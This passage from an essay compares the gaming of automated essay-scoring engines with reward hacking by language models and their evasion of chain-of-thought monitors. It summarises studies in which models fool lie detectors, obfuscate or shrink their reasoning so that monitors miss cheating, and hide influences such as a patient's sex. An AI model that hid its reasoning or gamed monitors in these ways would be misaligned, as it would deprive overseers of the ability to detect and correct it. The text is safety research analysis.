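The constant α controls the early gain, and β controls the later loss. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, picking from 4 drafts improves true quality by 0.61 and picking from 43 improves it by 0.83, but picking from 1,000 improves it by only 0.66. The small model's score keeps rising throughout. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 drafts, or about 10 nats.

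E-rater's critics would recognize their explanation for the decline. If longer answers are better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models give very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Random error in the grader can't explain the decline. In the earlier toy example, quality had a standard deviation of 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.6. However strongly we selected on the proxy, 1/(1 + 0.36), or 74%, of the apparent improvement would be real. Quality falls only if optimization reaches texts for which a higher proxy score no longer indicates higher quality, such as BABEL's essays.

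Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports reward hacking in robot control. With 75 candidates, a softer rule that didn't always pick the top-scoring one helped only modestly. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true quality has at most one peak as selection gets stronger, so a developer could stop at the peak, but finding it requires some samples of the true score.

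A decline doesn't always appear within the tested range. When Prasad and colleagues used Goodfire's probes to choose among up to 256 corrections, a selection pressure of about 4.5 nats, the success rate was still rising at 256. Gemini was again the judge, so the earlier caution about shared errors applies.

The main revision concerns the data behind the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

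σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the pressure in nats, M is the number of comparisons that trained the grader, σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given question. Once the pressure exceeds what the data can support, only more data raises the limit, and it does so very slowly. With p equal to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by 37%. In experiments with up to 8,192 candidate answers, the best quality that selection could reach did grow about this slowly. If essay engines behave similarly, a vendor can't do much about gaming just by collecting more graded essays.

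Aouad and colleagues did not use human judges or train the model that wrote the answers. Gao and colleagues trained theirs, but considered those models too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately and thought the curves might not hold for models that could. Both studies measure answer quality, so neither shows how quickly reasoning stops revealing misbehaviour.

### Where the comparison breaks down

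The essay record understates the risk that models will game monitors, because a model in training receives far more scores than a student does. A trick that students might need years to find and pass around could turn up within one training run. Developers can use a KL penalty to restrain the model, an option testing companies lack with students. A strong penalty worked well in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, but in Gao and colleagues' experiment the penalty improved true quality no more than stopping training early did.

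Human review also works better for essays than it would for reasoning. A rater who reads a BABEL essay can see that it is nonsense, however high its machine score, but successfully obfuscated reasoning contains no visible sign of misbehavior. Memorized essays are a closer comparison to obfuscated reasoning, because the text doesn't reveal that the writer lacks ability, and Pearson's readers often disagreed about whether a response used a template. A developer can still inspect what the model did, though this gets harder as the work gets more complex.

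A student can add or remove padding without affecting the argument, but a model that drops steps from its reasoning may no longer solve the task. Monitors should therefore be harder to game than essay features when the misbehaviour itself requires a lot of reasoning.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this protection on open models in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In one task, a difficult medical diagnosis, they looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical detail at least 24%, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned either effect. A model may therefore need written reasoning to reach a diagnosis and still use the patient's sex without writing about it. Bürger and colleagues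 expect monitoring to become reliable when the monitored behaviour itself needs many consecutive steps. An elaborate plan for sabotage might need that many steps, but a simple bias would not.

Companies also have a reason to cut useful reasoning, since generating it costs money. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI open model for shorter reasoning, a judge's rating of the reasoning's completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on hard science questions.

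Vendors change their essay-grading engines between versions, while a developer may keep the same monitor throughout a training run, which gives the model a fixed target. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to favour answers containing apologies, and proposes updating the reward model during training as the model being trained changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the optimization into k rounds with a new grader for each raises the final quality by βd × ln k, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains.

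Updating a reasoning monitor is harder still, because the developer needs examples of cheating that the monitor missed and won't find them by reading obfuscated reasoning. If the developer then uses the new monitor in the reward, the model can start learning to evade that one too. Keeping the monitor fixed at least avoids teaching the model to evade several monitors in turn.

### Five predictions

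The essay record suggests several things that should happen when developers train models with monitors.

| Prediction | Basis in essay grading | Evidence from monitors |
|---|---|---|
| A detector that catches known tricks will miss new ones | BABEL passed every advisory, and Pearson's template list went out of date | Supported |
| A signal lasts longer when it is kept out of the reward | ETS used e-rater on the GRE only for check scores | Supported, with exceptions |
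| Overall statistics can look healthy after the signal has failed | A few heavy padders barely change an engine's agreement with humans | Supported |
| A better reader of the same text will catch the gaming | Human raters recognize nonsense that e-rater rewards | Mostly contradicted |
| Disclosure will turn into padding once it earns points | Writers supply length and stock phrases because engines reward them | Untested |

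Cundy and Gleave's results are good evidence for the prediction about new tricks, since models found wordings that the lie detector missed. But with a very accurate detector, the model mostly told the truth. The essay record gave no reason to expect this, perhaps because a weak writer can't just decide to write well, while their model was always able to tell the truth.

OpenAI's monitor kept working on the model that it did not penalize, which supports keeping the monitor's signal out of the reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability can even rise during ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the training data. But keeping a monitor out of the reward doesn't help much if the reward contradicts the instructions. The main exception is Yan and Hewitt's experiment, where the monitor missed most of the cheating although nobody had graded the reasoning. In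 some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code".

The prediction about overall statistics has the clearest support. In Zhou and Tao's runs, the median monitor score was the same no matter how much the model cheated.

Better readers have helped less with reasoning than with essays. When Yan and Hewitt replaced a weak monitor with a much stronger one, their two monitorability scores rose by only 0.09 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the task where the model had learned to favour Gemini's answers, the stronger monitor caught no more cheating than the weak one, because the reasoning rarely mentioned the preference. Changing the model's training worked better. Anwar and colleagues started with a model trained to evade a monitor, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating. They then trained the model further to tie its reasoning more closely to its output,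 without any feedback from a monitor, and the share caught rose to 37%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, and the model also cheated much less.

It is still unclear whether disclosure would turn into padding. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for disclosure. A model earned 4 points if something in the prompt, such as pressure to deceive, led to the targeted answer and the reasoning said so. It lost 2 points if only the answer or only the reasoning showed the influence, and got 0 if neither did. The researchers trained three models this way with one monitor and tested them with three others. Monitorability rose in all nine combinations, by 0.75 to 30.5 points out of 100. False alarms lower the monitorability score, so the gain was probably not just from mentioning the prompt more often.

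However, each model went through the training data only once, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether the models would hide their reasoning when told to. Another drawback is that their reward gives 4 points to a model that gives in to pressure to deceive and admits it in its reasoning, but none to a model that ignores the pressure and answers honestly.
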